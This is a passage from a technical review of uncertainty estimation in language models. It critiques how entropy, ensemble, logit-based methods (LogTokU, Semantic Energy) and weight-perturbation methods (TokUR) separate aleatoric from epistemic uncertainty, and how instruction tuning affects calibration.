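Every row has the same prediction and the same total, but the uncertainty can be entirely aleatoric, entirely epistemic or a mixture. Confident predictions have the same problem. If the model gives one answer a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01, its entropy is only 0.06. The divergence is 0.01 if the favoured answer is the only right one, 1.61 if both are equally right, and 4.61 if only the other is right.

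Tomov and colleagues prove more generally that, for any prediction over $K$ answers, the divergence is 0 if the true distribution matches the prediction. It is at least $\log K$ if the true distribution puts all its probability on the answer with the lowest predicted probability. No function of the predicted probabilities can therefore separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The proof does not cover raw logits, which is one reason some researchers treat them as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of probabilities.

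### Token entropy also counts wording

Token entropy also counts the choice between "Paris" and "It's Paris". If a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three ways of naming Paris as the capital of France, the entropy over texts is 1.03 nats, although the answer is the same each time. In general,

$$H(\text{text}) = H(\text{meaning}) + H(\text{text} \mid \text{meaning})$$

Summing the token entropies along each answer, and averaging over sampled answers, gives the left-hand side. Semantic entropy estimates only $H(\text{meaning})$.

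The wording term could count as aleatoric, because people phrase the same fact in different ways and no amount of training would let a model predict which phrasing comes next. But this uncertainty is about the next word, not about whether Paris is the capital of France.

### What an ensemble adds

Several models together can show a kind of doubt that a single distribution hides. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, examine the standard decomposition for an ensemble. If $M$ models make predictions $p_1, \ldots, p_M$ with average $\bar{p}$, then

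$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{"aleatoric"}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{"epistemic"}}$$

where $I$ is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model. It equals the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy. If two models both predict 50/50, all the entropies are 0.69 and the mutual information is 0. If one predicts 90/10 and the other 10/90, the average is still 50/50, but each model's entropy is only 0.33, so the mutual information is 0.37.

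Wimmer and colleagues accept the decomposition but dispute that its terms measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. When models lack knowledge, their entropies are unreliable too, so the average entropy mixes both kinds of uncertainty and can be higher or lower than the true aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose an ensemble has learned nothing about a question with two candidate answers, and its predictions are spread evenly from 0/100 to 100/0. The average entropy is 0.50 nats, but the true aleatoric uncertainty could be anywhere from 0 to 0.69 nats.

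The mutual information in that example is only 0.19. It would reach its maximum of 0.69 if half the models were certain of one answer and half of the other. Wimmer and colleagues object that complete ignorance should get the highest epistemic score. They also warn that a typical ensemble of five to ten members samples the possible predictions coarsely, which affects the epistemic estimate most.

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, reach a similar conclusion by asking how much entropy would remain after unlimited training data. The average entropy of today's models only estimates that quantity, and can be far off. For example, if every model gives the same popular misconception a probability of 0.95 and the truth 0.05, the mutual information is 0, so the decomposition counts all the uncertainty as aleatoric even though the question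 has one right answer.

### Why entropy works when there is one right answer

Tomov and colleagues explain why entropy scores still detect many errors. Most test questions have a single right answer, so their aleatoric uncertainty is 0 and their epistemic uncertainty reduces to $-\log p(\text{right answer})$. Two theorems connect this quantity to the entropy of the model's answers.

One theorem states that high entropy implies high epistemic uncertainty. When entropy is high, no answer can have nearly all the probability, not even the right one. If $\alpha$ is the largest probability that any answer can have when the entropy is at least $\delta$, the epistemic uncertainty is at least $-\log \alpha$. With two candidate answers and an entropy of 0.5 nats, neither answer can have a probability above about 0.80, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.22. With ten candidates, the same entropy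 allows one answer to reach 0.91, which lowers the bound to 0.09.

The other theorem states that low entropy implies low epistemic uncertainty with high probability, but not with certainty. Low entropy means that one answer has most of the probability, at least $\gamma$, and that answer may be wrong. Each such mistake adds at least $-\log(1-\gamma)$ to the model's loss on that question. A model with a low average loss $\bar{L}$ therefore cannot make many of them. For an entropy threshold $\delta$ of at most $\log 2$,

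$$\Pr(\text{EU} \le -\log\gamma \mid H \le \delta) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\bar{L}}{-\log(1-\gamma)\,\Pr(H \le \delta)}$$

where EU is the epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the threshold is 0.20 nats, which makes $\gamma$ about 0.95, and 80% of questions fall below it. If the average loss is 0.3, at least 87% of those questions have low epistemic uncertainty. If it is 1, the guarantee falls to 58%.

Confident errors are the exceptions. The theorem limits how common they can be on questions that the model mostly answers well. This limit is weak on questions where the average loss is high, which may include the ones a user most wants to check.

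For ensembles, the mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction. When there is one right answer, high mutual information therefore implies high epistemic uncertainty.

### What happens when several answers are right

Both guarantees fail when a question can have several right answers. High entropy may then reflect the true spread of answers, and low entropy may mean that the model has left out correct ones. Testing this requires questions with known answer distributions, so Tomov and colleagues added estimated distributions to two existing datasets, MAQA and AmbigQA.

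MAQA* and AmbigQA* are annotated versions of the MAQA and AmbigQA datasets, with 468 and 2,553 questions, that give a "true" probability for each answer. Each question was first rewritten to ask for exactly one answer, such as "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" A search of English Wikipedia then found passages containing both a keyword from the question and a candidate answer, and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model checked whether each passage stated the fact. An answer's "true" probability is its share of the confirmed passages. For the fire triangle question, heat had 31 passages, fuel 32 and oxygen 25, which gives an entropy of 1.1 nats. For a question asking for a princess in the film *Frozen*, Elsa had 188 and Anna 91, which gives an entropy of 0.63 nats.

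The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. They used the base version of each model, trained only to predict text, and the instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. For each question, they drew 30 answers, grouped them by meaning and computed the divergence from the true distribution. The table shows the chance that, of two questions, the one with the higher uncertainty score also has the higher divergence. As with AUROC, a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

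| Score, range over models | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Sequence probability | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| SAR | 0.73–0.86 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Neural-network probe | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
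| Mutual information, three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

The sequence probability is the probability of the most likely answer that beam search finds. Iterative prompting, which was designed for ambiguous questions, tests whether putting a wrong answer in the prompt changes the model's own answer. The probes are small models that Tomov and colleagues trained to predict the divergence using the language model's internal state just before it answers.

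Every score does much worse on the ambiguous questions, and most are close to chance on MAQA*. The drop is smaller on AmbigQA*, where many questions have one dominant answer. When Tomov and colleagues used semantic entropy to predict whether Gemma's divergence on a question was above or below $\log 1.5$, the AUROC was 0.78 on AmbigQA* and 0.54 on MAQA*. The paper's summary, that methods degrade to near-random performance, therefore fits MAQA* better than AmbigQA*.

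On the most ambiguous questions, the relationship reverses, and higher entropy tends to go with lower divergence. If many answers are about equally right, a model that puts most of its probability on one of them must be far from the true distribution.

The contrast grows with model size. Across Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA*. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models often lack the answers and give varied guesses, so high entropy does indicate ignorance, whereas in larger models it more often reflects real ambiguity.

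The experiment does not measure how well the scores detect wrong answers. Suppose one model always answers "oxygen" to the fire-triangle question and another always answers "carbon". Both have an entropy of 0. The first has a divergence of about 2.2 nats because it never answers "heat" or "fuel", and the second has a divergence of about 3.5 nats. For a user who would accept any right answer, only the second model gives wrong answers. Entropy would also wrongly flag a model that divides its answers evenly among heat, fuel and oxygen, since its entropy is 1.1 nats and it is never wrong.

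Tomov and colleagues give the example of an ensemble in which each model is certain of a different answer and all the answers are equally right. Mutual information is then at its maximum, even though the average of the models' predictions matches the true distribution exactly. Each individual model is still far from that distribution. The example shows that mutual information can misjudge the average of several models, but it is weaker evidence about comparisons that use other models to judge one reference model.

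### Are word counts a fair stand-in for the truth?

Tomov and colleagues give several reasons to trust counts from text. Earlier studies found that models do better on facts that appear often in their training data, and that their answer probabilities correlate with such counts. In theory, a model trained on unlimited text should also approach the distribution in that text, though Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models do so.

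Counts from two other text collections, RedPajama and the Pile, gave similar distributions. Semantic entropy scored 0.55 on MAQA* with Wikipedia or RedPajama and 0.53 with the Pile, although the Pile version has only 120 questions. The researchers also allowed for error in the counts by treating each true distribution as uncertain. Under the loosest assumption, the score fell to 0.50, so noisy counts are unlikely to explain the poor results.

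Stable counts may still measure the wrong thing. Elsa may appear in twice as many passages as Anna because people write about her more, but both names are equally correct answers to "What is the name of one princess in *Frozen*?" The counts are a reasonable estimate of what a model would learn from text, but they are less reliable for judging which answers are correct or how often a person would give each one.

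Two choices by Tomov and colleagues also affect the numbers. They discarded questions if any candidate answer had no passages, which favours well-documented facts. They assigned a probability of 0.01 to any correct answer missing from a model's 30 samples. In the fire-triangle example, the omission of "fuel" by itself adds about 1.3 nats to the divergence, so much of the measured epistemic uncertainty may reflect missing answers.

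The published formula for the model's distribution weights each sampled answer by its probability, although sampling already favours probable answers. If the code does the same, a model that matched the *Frozen* counts exactly would appear to split its answers about 80/20 instead of 67/33. This could change the scores, but it does not affect the proof that probabilities alone cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

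### How instruction tuning changes token probabilities

Token probabilities come closest to measuring aleatoric uncertainty in base models. These models are trained to minimise cross-entropy, which is lowest when the model's distribution matches that of the text. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that this training also tends to make base models calibrated over meanings. If a model gave its main answers a probability of 70% but they were right only 60% of the time, lowering that probability would reduce the loss, and the change is easy enough that training should produce it.

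Their experimental results are largely consistent with this. They drew 50 answers per question from models of many sizes and grouped the answers by meaning. Base models were nearly always well calibrated when they gave a short answer or a full sentence. Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. Models were also poorly calibrated on mathematical problems when they wrote out their reasoning, including base models, which became underconfident.

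Token entropy can reflect epistemic uncertainty even when a model is well calibrated. Suppose a base model gives its best answer a probability of 0.5 on a set of trivia questions and is right half the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but if each question has one right answer, all of its uncertainty is epistemic.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured how instruction tuning affects the probabilities of answer tokens. It compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but it also raised the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by 13.1 points. Using the chat format added another 2.7 points to the error. In total, the error rose from 0.06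 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B, but from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B.

Researchers disagree about which stage of training harms calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory predicts calibration after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, because this stage also uses cross-entropy. The theory does not predict it for methods that train on preferences or rewards. In one family of Mistral models, the version with only supervised fine-tuning was better calibrated than the one that also had direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones.

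But *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can itself degrade calibration significantly. One proposed reason is that the fine-tuning examples differ from the test questions. This is compatible with the theory, which assumes that the two are similar. Label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability to other tokens during training, reduced the calibration error with little loss of accuracy.

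*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) tests the aleatoric label more directly, because its prompts state the true distribution. The researchers asked GPT-4o to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and it chose A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it gave 0.70 and 0.30. The aleatoric uncertainty was 0.61 nats by construction, but the model's choices did not vary.

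The collapse is visible in the logits. For some prompts, the top logit exceeded the second by more than 14, so the second option was less than a millionth as likely as the first. No ordinary temperature setting would restore the intended variation.

Jang and colleagues then compared base and instruction-tuned models by total variation distance, which runs from 0 for a perfect match with the stated distribution to 1 for no overlap. The average distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen. For OLMo-2, whose developers released a version from every stage, the distance increased each time:

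| OLMo-2 after each training stage | Distance from the stated distribution |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| DPO | 0.411 |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | 0.442 |

Additional training alone does not explain the trend. A Qwen model with extra training on code but no instruction tuning scored 0.168, slightly better than its base model's 0.203.

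Tomov and colleagues saw a similar collapse on ambiguous questions, which are a different task from generating random numbers. On MAQA* and AmbigQA*, the entropy of instruction-tuned models was zero for most questions. This collapse can also hurt error detection. On TriviaQA, the score for semantic entropy fell after instruction tuning from 0.91 to 0.76 for Gemma and from 0.87 to 0.73 for Qwen, although it rose from 0.80 to 0.84 for Llama. Poor calibration alone would not cause such a fall, because raising the confidence of every answer need not change how the answers rank by confidence.

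*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes part of the problem to how benchmarks are scored. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so developers who train models for high scores encourage confident guessing.

### What researchers mean by "aleatoric"

Part of the dispute arises because researchers use "aleatoric uncertainty" to mean different things. Hamidieh and colleagues use it for the variation among one model's answers, so their calculation doesn't involve a true distribution of answers.

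| Source | What "aleatoric" refers to | How the researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Hüllermeier and Waegeman | Uncertainty that cannot be reduced | No single measure |
| Tomov and colleagues | Several right answers to one question | Entropy of the estimated true distribution |
| Hamidieh and colleagues | Variation in one model's answers | Differences in meaning between samples |
| Wang and colleagues | Randomness during generation | Performance on familiar kinds of question |
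| Guo and colleagues | Ambiguity in the prompt | Change in meaning when the model clarifies the question |

Wang, Moktar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in LLMs*, use the type of dataset to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. They treat errors on familiar kinds of question as aleatoric, reasoning that the model should have learned the answers, and errors on questions about invented entities as epistemic. They conclude that token-based scores are better suited to aleatoric uncertainty. But their results depend heavily on who judges the answers. On the invented entities, mean token entropy ranked Llama-2-7b-chat's answers worse than chance when a Gemma model judged them, but was the best of twelve methods when people did. A model may also not have learned the answer to a familiar kind of question, so the choice of dataset does not isolate either kind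 of uncertainty.

Guo, Tsai and Lin (2025), in *Uncertainty Profiles for LLMs*, nearly reverse Hamidieh and colleagues' labels. They ask a model to check its own answers and call the entropy of the checked answers epistemic. This entropy identified difficult questions with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.96 on three datasets, while their measure of ambiguity in the prompt performed close to chance. But they defined a question as difficult if the model answered it correctly in fewer than 70% of 32 attempts. When a question has one right answer, widely varying answers already imply low accuracy, so part of the high AUROC follows from this definition.

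These definitions support different conclusions. If uncertainty is irreducible, more training data or a better model won't help, and the user may need to accept several answers. If it comes from an ambiguous prompt, a clearer question may remove it. Under Hamidieh and colleagues' usage, we can conclude only that the model would probably give a different answer if asked again.

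## Can one model's logits show what it does not know?

Probabilities alone cannot separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, but researchers have built epistemic scores from two other sources of information in a single model. One is the overall level of the raw logits, which the softmax discards. The other is how much the predictions change when the model's weights are changed slightly.

### Treating logits as evidence

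Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, argue that token probabilities don't show whether a model knows several answers or none. When they asked LLaMA-2 to name a president, the most likely first token had a probability of only 0.377, because the model could have named many presidents. When they asked about the future of the universe, an unsolved problem, the probability was very high. They attribute this to the model having learned only one hypothesis. A score based on probability would therefore make the answer to the easy question look less reliable.

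Ma and colleagues compare two hypothetical models. One is trained on a question 3 times, with the answers a, b and c. The other is trained on it 3,000 times, with the same three answers in equal numbers. Both should give each answer a probability of one third, although the second has far more evidence. Ma and colleagues propose that the logits preserve this difference. Training on a token raises its logit, so high logits should mean that the model was trained on many similar cases.

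Their method, LogTokU, treats the $K$ largest logits at a position as the parameters $\alpha_1, \ldots, \alpha_K$ of a Dirichlet distribution. The parameters work like counts of past observations. Counts of 3 and 3 suggest the same 50/50 split as counts of 300 and 300, but the larger counts leave much less doubt about it. With $\alpha_0$ as the total of the parameters, the two scores for a token are

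$$\text{AU} = \psi(\alpha_0+1) - \frac{1}{\alpha_0}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k\,\psi(\alpha_k+1), \qquad \text{EU} = \frac{K}{\alpha_0 + K}$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large values. AU, the aleatoric score, is the average entropy of the probabilities that the Dirichlet distribution describes. EU, the epistemic score, is 1 when there is no evidence and falls towards 0 as the logits rise.

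The two scores give four combinations, which Ma and colleagues illustrate with tokens from LLaMA-2's answer to a medical question.

| AU | EU | Interpretation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model lacks knowledge | "Chromium", a metal it recommends for diabetes |
| Low | High | It lacks knowledge but has one suggestion | "Glucomannan", repeated from earlier in the answer |
| Low | Low | It is sure of one token | "has been" |
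| High | Low | It knows several suitable tokens | A comma |

To score a whole answer, they define a token's reliability as $1/(\text{AU} \times \text{EU})$ and average it over the least reliable tokens. They count only the first combination in the table as unreliable. A confident error would have a low AU, so under this reading it would count as reliable whatever its EU.

AU can also be high when the model strongly favors one token, because the formula uses the proportions of the logits, which are not the model's probabilities. Logits of 20 and 18 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, with an entropy of 0.37 nats. But the mean of the Dirichlet distribution is 20/38 and 18/38, or about 0.53 and 0.47, so AU is 0.68, close to the maximum of 0.69. With logits of 30, 10 and 10, the model gives the first token a probability of almost 1, but AU is still 0.93, where the maximum is 1.10.

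### How well LogTokU detects errors

The most direct test of EU used tweets that could have several emotion labels. The model gave its most likely label and could add the second most likely. A correct second label earned a point, but an incorrect one could lose the point already earned. LogTokU added the second label when EU was low. Across six LLaMA models, its normalised score was 1.6 to 11.4 percentage points above that of the best alternative. This is some evidence that EU can indicate when a model has more than one good answer.

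Ma and colleagues then tested error detection on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They labelled answers with BLEURT, which measures similarity to a reference answer, and separately with a Llama 3 judge.

| Average AUROC over six models | BLEURT labels | Llama 3 labels |
|---|---|---|
| LogTokU | 0.730 | 0.610 |
| Token entropy | 0.675 | 0.582 |
| Token probability | 0.648 | 0.561 |
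| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.544 | 0.569 |

LogTokU's lead over token entropy shrinks by about half when a language model judges the answers. Under the same judging, a version of semantic entropy matches LogTokU on LLaMA-2 70B.

LogTokU's lead over entropy also depends on which tokens are averaged, although Ma and colleagues suggest that LogTokU needs no special weighting for unimportant tokens such as commas, because it assigns them a low EU. With LLaMA-2 13B, averaging over the 25 least reliable tokens gave an AUROC of 0.798 for LogTokU and 0.725 for entropy. Averaging over all tokens gave 0.691 and 0.688. The question-answering tests also use only the product of AU and EU, so they do not show whether the gain comes from EU or from LogTokU's unusual version of AU.

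### Does training fix the level of the logits?

Logits of 20 and 18 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 30 and 28. With $K = 2$, EU is 2/(38 + 2) = 0.050 for the lower pair and 2/(58 + 2) = 0.033 for the higher pair. Under LogTokU, the higher pair therefore indicates more knowledge. But language models learn by minimising cross-entropy, which depends only on the probabilities and does not change when a constant is added to every logit.

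Ma and colleagues use this same example and reply that gradient descent constrains the level in practice. They rewrite cross-entropy as the loss used in evidential deep learning, a method that trains networks to output Dirichlet distributions, plus a remainder $R$ that is supposed to keep the logits in check. If $z_c$ is the logit of the correct token,

$$\underbrace{-\log\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}}_{\text{cross-entropy}} = \underbrace{-\log\frac{z_c+1}{\sum_j (z_j+1)}}_{\text{evidential loss}} + R$$

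The equation holds only because $R$ is cross-entropy minus the evidential loss. One could write cross-entropy as any other loss plus a remainder in the same way. Suppose the token with the higher logit is correct. For logits of 20 and 18, the evidential loss is 0.644 and $R$ is −0.517. For logits of 30 and 28, they are 0.660 and −0.533. The changes cancel, so cross-entropy is 0.127 in both cases, and training on it does not favor either pair of logits.

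The paper also offers a proof that evidence accumulates during training. It treats the logits as if training adjusted them directly. A step with learning rate $\eta$ raises the correct token's logit by $\eta(1-p_c)$ and lowers the logit of every other token $j$ by $\eta p_j$. These changes add up to zero over the whole vocabulary. If the correct token is among the top $K$, the sum of the top $K$ logits rises by $\eta$ times the probability outside the top $K$, which is usually tiny, as Moslonka and colleagues found for Mistral Small. If the correct token is outside the top $K$, the sum falls.

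The same update rule undermines the thought experiment. Once the model gives a, b and c probabilities of one third each, training on answer a raises its logit by $\frac{2}{3}\eta$ and lowers the other two by $\frac{1}{3}\eta$. After one small step on each answer, all three logits are almost back where they started. Training on the question 3,000 times would then leave hardly more evidence than training on it often enough to learn the three probabilities. Real training changes weights that many contexts share, so familiar contexts may still get higher logits, but the proof does not establish this.

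Every score of this kind has a more general limitation. Probabilities determine the logits only up to an additive constant. If a score ignores that constant, it is a function of the probabilities, and the proof by Tomov and colleagues shows that it cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Any other score depends on the constant, which cross-entropy does not determine.

The constant can even differ between positions. In a typical model, each logit is the product of the model's internal state at that position and a vector for the token. Adding the same vector to every token's vector shifts all the logits at a position by the same amount, but that amount depends on the internal state. The altered model would write the same text with the same probabilities, yet EU could rank the tokens differently.

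Logit levels may still carry information. Many models fit the data equally well but differ in logit level, and the starting weights and the penalties on large weights influence which of these models training reaches. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with the same lead author, gives this influence as the reason logits behave like a measure of evidence, and concedes that cross-entropy itself does not make them one. It also cites earlier findings that logits tend to be higher for inputs that resemble the training data. The case for LogTokU therefore rests on its test results rather than its derivation.

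### Problems with evidential deep learning itself

LogTokU borrows its formulas from evidential deep learning, where the total evidence is part of what the network learns to output. Critics doubt that this total measures epistemic uncertainty even in networks trained this way. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) analyses the losses that such networks minimise.

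Some of these losses score only the average prediction of the Dirichlet distribution. Parameters of 2 and 1 give an average of 2/3 and 1/3, and so do parameters of 200 and 100, so the loss cannot determine the total evidence. Other losses average the error over the whole distribution and are lowest when it shrinks to a single point, which leaves no epistemic uncertainty, however little data the network has seen.

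Developers therefore add a regulariser, a term that penalises low uncertainty. Jürgens and colleagues show that its strength sets an "uncertainty budget" for the training data as a whole. The size of the epistemic score thus depends on the strength the developer chooses.

They checked this on an artificial two-class problem. To see how much predictions should vary with limited data, they drew 100 new training sets and trained an ordinary network on each. The evidential networks' uncertainty differed substantially from that variation, especially in regions without training data, and changing the regulariser did not remove the gap. When they trained networks 40 times on the same 1,000 examples with different starting weights, the Dirichlet parameters varied widely from run to run under the loss that scores only the average prediction.

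LogTokU needs epistemic uncertainty to shrink as data accumulate, but *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) cites a finding that many common evidential losses do not ensure this. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that when evidential methods succeed on practical tasks, they do so despite quantifying uncertainty poorly.

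Defenders of the method usually claim only that its scores may rank inputs usefully, which is all that tasks such as spotting unfamiliar inputs require. Jürgens and colleagues accept this. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which uses the method, treats it as a heuristic that can give a reasonable proxy for uncertainty.

These theorems do not apply directly to an ordinary language model, because it is trained with a different loss. But the central objection, that the loss does not fix the amount of evidence, applies at least as strongly, because cross-entropy lacks the regulariser that acts on an evidential network's evidence. The modest defence also applies. AUROC depends only on ranking, so LogTokU could detect errors even if an EU of 0.05 had no meaning on its own.

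The choice of formula can also change the ranking. *probly* (2026) describes a standard evidential set-up in which each parameter is $e^{z}+1$ instead of the logit $z$, and the epistemic score is $K$ divided by the sum of the parameters. LogTokU gives logits of 20 and 5 a higher epistemic uncertainty than logits of 14 and 14 (0.074 against 0.067), while the exponential version gives them a score about 200 times lower. Nothing in a language model's training indicates which conversion is right.

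### Semantic Energy

Semantic Energy applies the idea to groups of sampled answers. It is meant for cases where all the sampled answers have the same meaning, since semantic entropy is then zero whether they are right or wrong.

The method samples $n$ answers and groups them by meaning, as semantic entropy does. It then averages the logits of the tokens that the model chose in each answer. The uncertainty of a group $C$ is

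$$U(C) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in C} \frac{1}{T_x}\sum_{t=1}^{T_x} z(x_t)$$

where $T_x$ is the number of tokens in answer $x$ and $z(x_t)$ is the logit of its token at position $t$. The name comes from physics, where low energy means a stable state, and the method treats the negative logit as energy.

The formula multiplies the group's share of the samples by its average logit and makes the result negative. It therefore combines self-consistency with a token-level score, and adding a constant to every logit changes how much each counts. Suppose all five answers to question A agree, with an average logit of 15, while three of five answers to question B agree, with an average logit of 30. The scores are −15 and −18, so B looks more reliable. Adding 20 to every logit changes no probability, but the scores become −35 and −30, and A now looks more reliable.

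Ma and colleagues tested the method on trivia questions in English and Chinese. The "unanimous" columns cover questions where all the sampled answers had the same meaning.

| Model and dataset | Semantic entropy, AUROC | Semantic Energy, AUROC | Unanimous answers that were wrong | Semantic Energy, AUROC on unanimous answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese SimpleQA | 0.716 | 0.761 | 44% | 0.667 |
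| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 25% | 0.621 |
| ERNIE-21B, Chinese SimpleQA | 0.774 | 0.802 | 23% | 0.589 |
| ERNIE-21B, TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 14% | 0.658 |

Semantic entropy has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the unanimous answers because it gives them all the same value. An AUROC between 0.59 and 0.67 is therefore an improvement in detecting the errors that self-consistency misses. The signal is still weak, because the score rates a right answer as more uncertain than a wrong one at least a third of the time.

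The experiment does not show that the gain comes from information that the softmax discards. The logit of a chosen token is the sum of two parts:

$$z(x_t) = \log p(x_t) + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The first part is the log-probability, and only the second depends on the level. When all the answers agree, Semantic Energy is minus the average of this sum. The length-normalised log-probability also varies between unanimous answers, so it might detect some of the same errors. Ma and colleagues compare their method only with semantic entropy, so their results don't show whether the second part adds anything beyond the log-probability.

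### Changing the model's weights

*TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) makes small random changes to one model's weights and measures how much the predictions vary, rather than looking at how large the logits are. It measures this variation with the same mutual information that researchers apply to ensembles. The idea is that a prediction should be stable if the model has learned it firmly.

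The unaltered model writes the answer. For each token, the method then creates two altered versions of the model and gets a prediction from each. It alters them by adding noise only to the query and key matrices, which determine how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and rank 8, so it changes each matrix along only eight directions.

TokUR treats the altered versions as a small ensemble and splits each token's total uncertainty into an aleatoric part and an epistemic part, the mutual information. The total or either part, summed over the tokens, can serve as the score for an answer.

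The size of the epistemic part depends on how much noise is added. Above a standard deviation of about 0.2, uncertainty rose sharply because the altered models no longer resembled the original. Zhang and colleagues chose a standard deviation of 0.1 after testing several values, not by estimating how uncertain the weights are. The epistemic part therefore measures sensitivity to a particular kind of noise, and that sensitivity may or may not track missing knowledge.

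On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, total uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.806 for Llama 3.2 1B and 0.825 for Llama 3.1 8B. The best competing methods scored 0.718 and 0.764. But most of this lead comes from adding up the scores instead of averaging them, because wrong solutions tend to be longer. The main comparison sets TokUR's sums against the average log-probability. An additional experiment on the 1B model puts the methods on an equal footing:

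| AUROC, Llama 3.2 1B | MATH500 | GSM8K | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Summed over tokens** | | | |
| Negative log-probability | 0.794 | 0.737 | 0.826 |
| TokUR, aleatoric | 0.806 | 0.750 | 0.835 |
| TokUR, epistemic | 0.797 | 0.718 | 0.829 |
| **Averaged over tokens** | | | |
| Negative log-probability | 0.554 | 0.690 | 0.538 |
| TokUR, aleatoric | 0.570 | 0.709 | 0.560 |
| TokUR, epistemic | 0.616 | 0.660 | 0.621 |
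| **Length of the answer alone** | 0.763 | 0.657 | 0.787 |

When both scores are summed over tokens, TokUR beats plain log-probability by only about 0.01, and the number of tokens alone does nearly as well on the two harder datasets, MATH500 and DeepScaleR. With averaged scores, the epistemic part of TokUR leads by 0.06 to 0.08 on those two datasets but trails on GSM8K, which contains school arithmetic. This suggests that weight noise provides some information beyond length and token probability, but not consistently.

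Splitting uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts did little to improve error detection. Across four models and three mathematical datasets, the summed epistemic part detected errors better than the summed aleatoric part in only one of 12 comparisons. The split was more useful for choosing among several solutions to the same problem. With 16 samples per problem from the 1B model, choosing by the epistemic part solved 28.3% of MATH500, compared with 26.4% for choosing by log-probability and 25.6% for a single greedy answer.

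Results outside mathematics were mixed. On three kinds of logic puzzle, epistemic uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.71, while the competing methods were near or below chance. It failed on FactScore, which checks the individual facts in longer texts and was the task closest to detecting factual hallucinations. Overall, 52.4% of the facts were correct. This rose to 61.5% in the half of the texts with the lowest aleatoric uncertainty, but fell to 45.3% in the half with the lowest epistemic uncertainty.

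TokUR needs access to the weights and two extra passes through the model for every token. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem for real-time use and that their estimates have high variance. The method can also miss logical errors that span several steps.

Distillation can remove the need for repeated passes. In *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025) trained a student model to output a Dirichlet distribution that matches the spread of a teacher's predictions over many prompts. The student ran 11 to 36 times faster. The objection to LogTokU's use of ordinary logits is weaker here because the total evidence has a training target: it should be low when the teacher's predictions are widely spread. However, Nemani et al. tested only text classification, and the student can only reproduce the uncertainty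 in the teacher's predictions.

### Can logits be compared between models?

Raw logits from different models have no common scale. If two models give identical probabilities but one has logits that are 10 higher (30 and 28 instead of 20 and 18, for example), LogTokU assigns that model a lower EU. The lower EU is not evidence that the model knows more. Taking the answer with the lowest EU from a group of models would therefore favour models with high logits.

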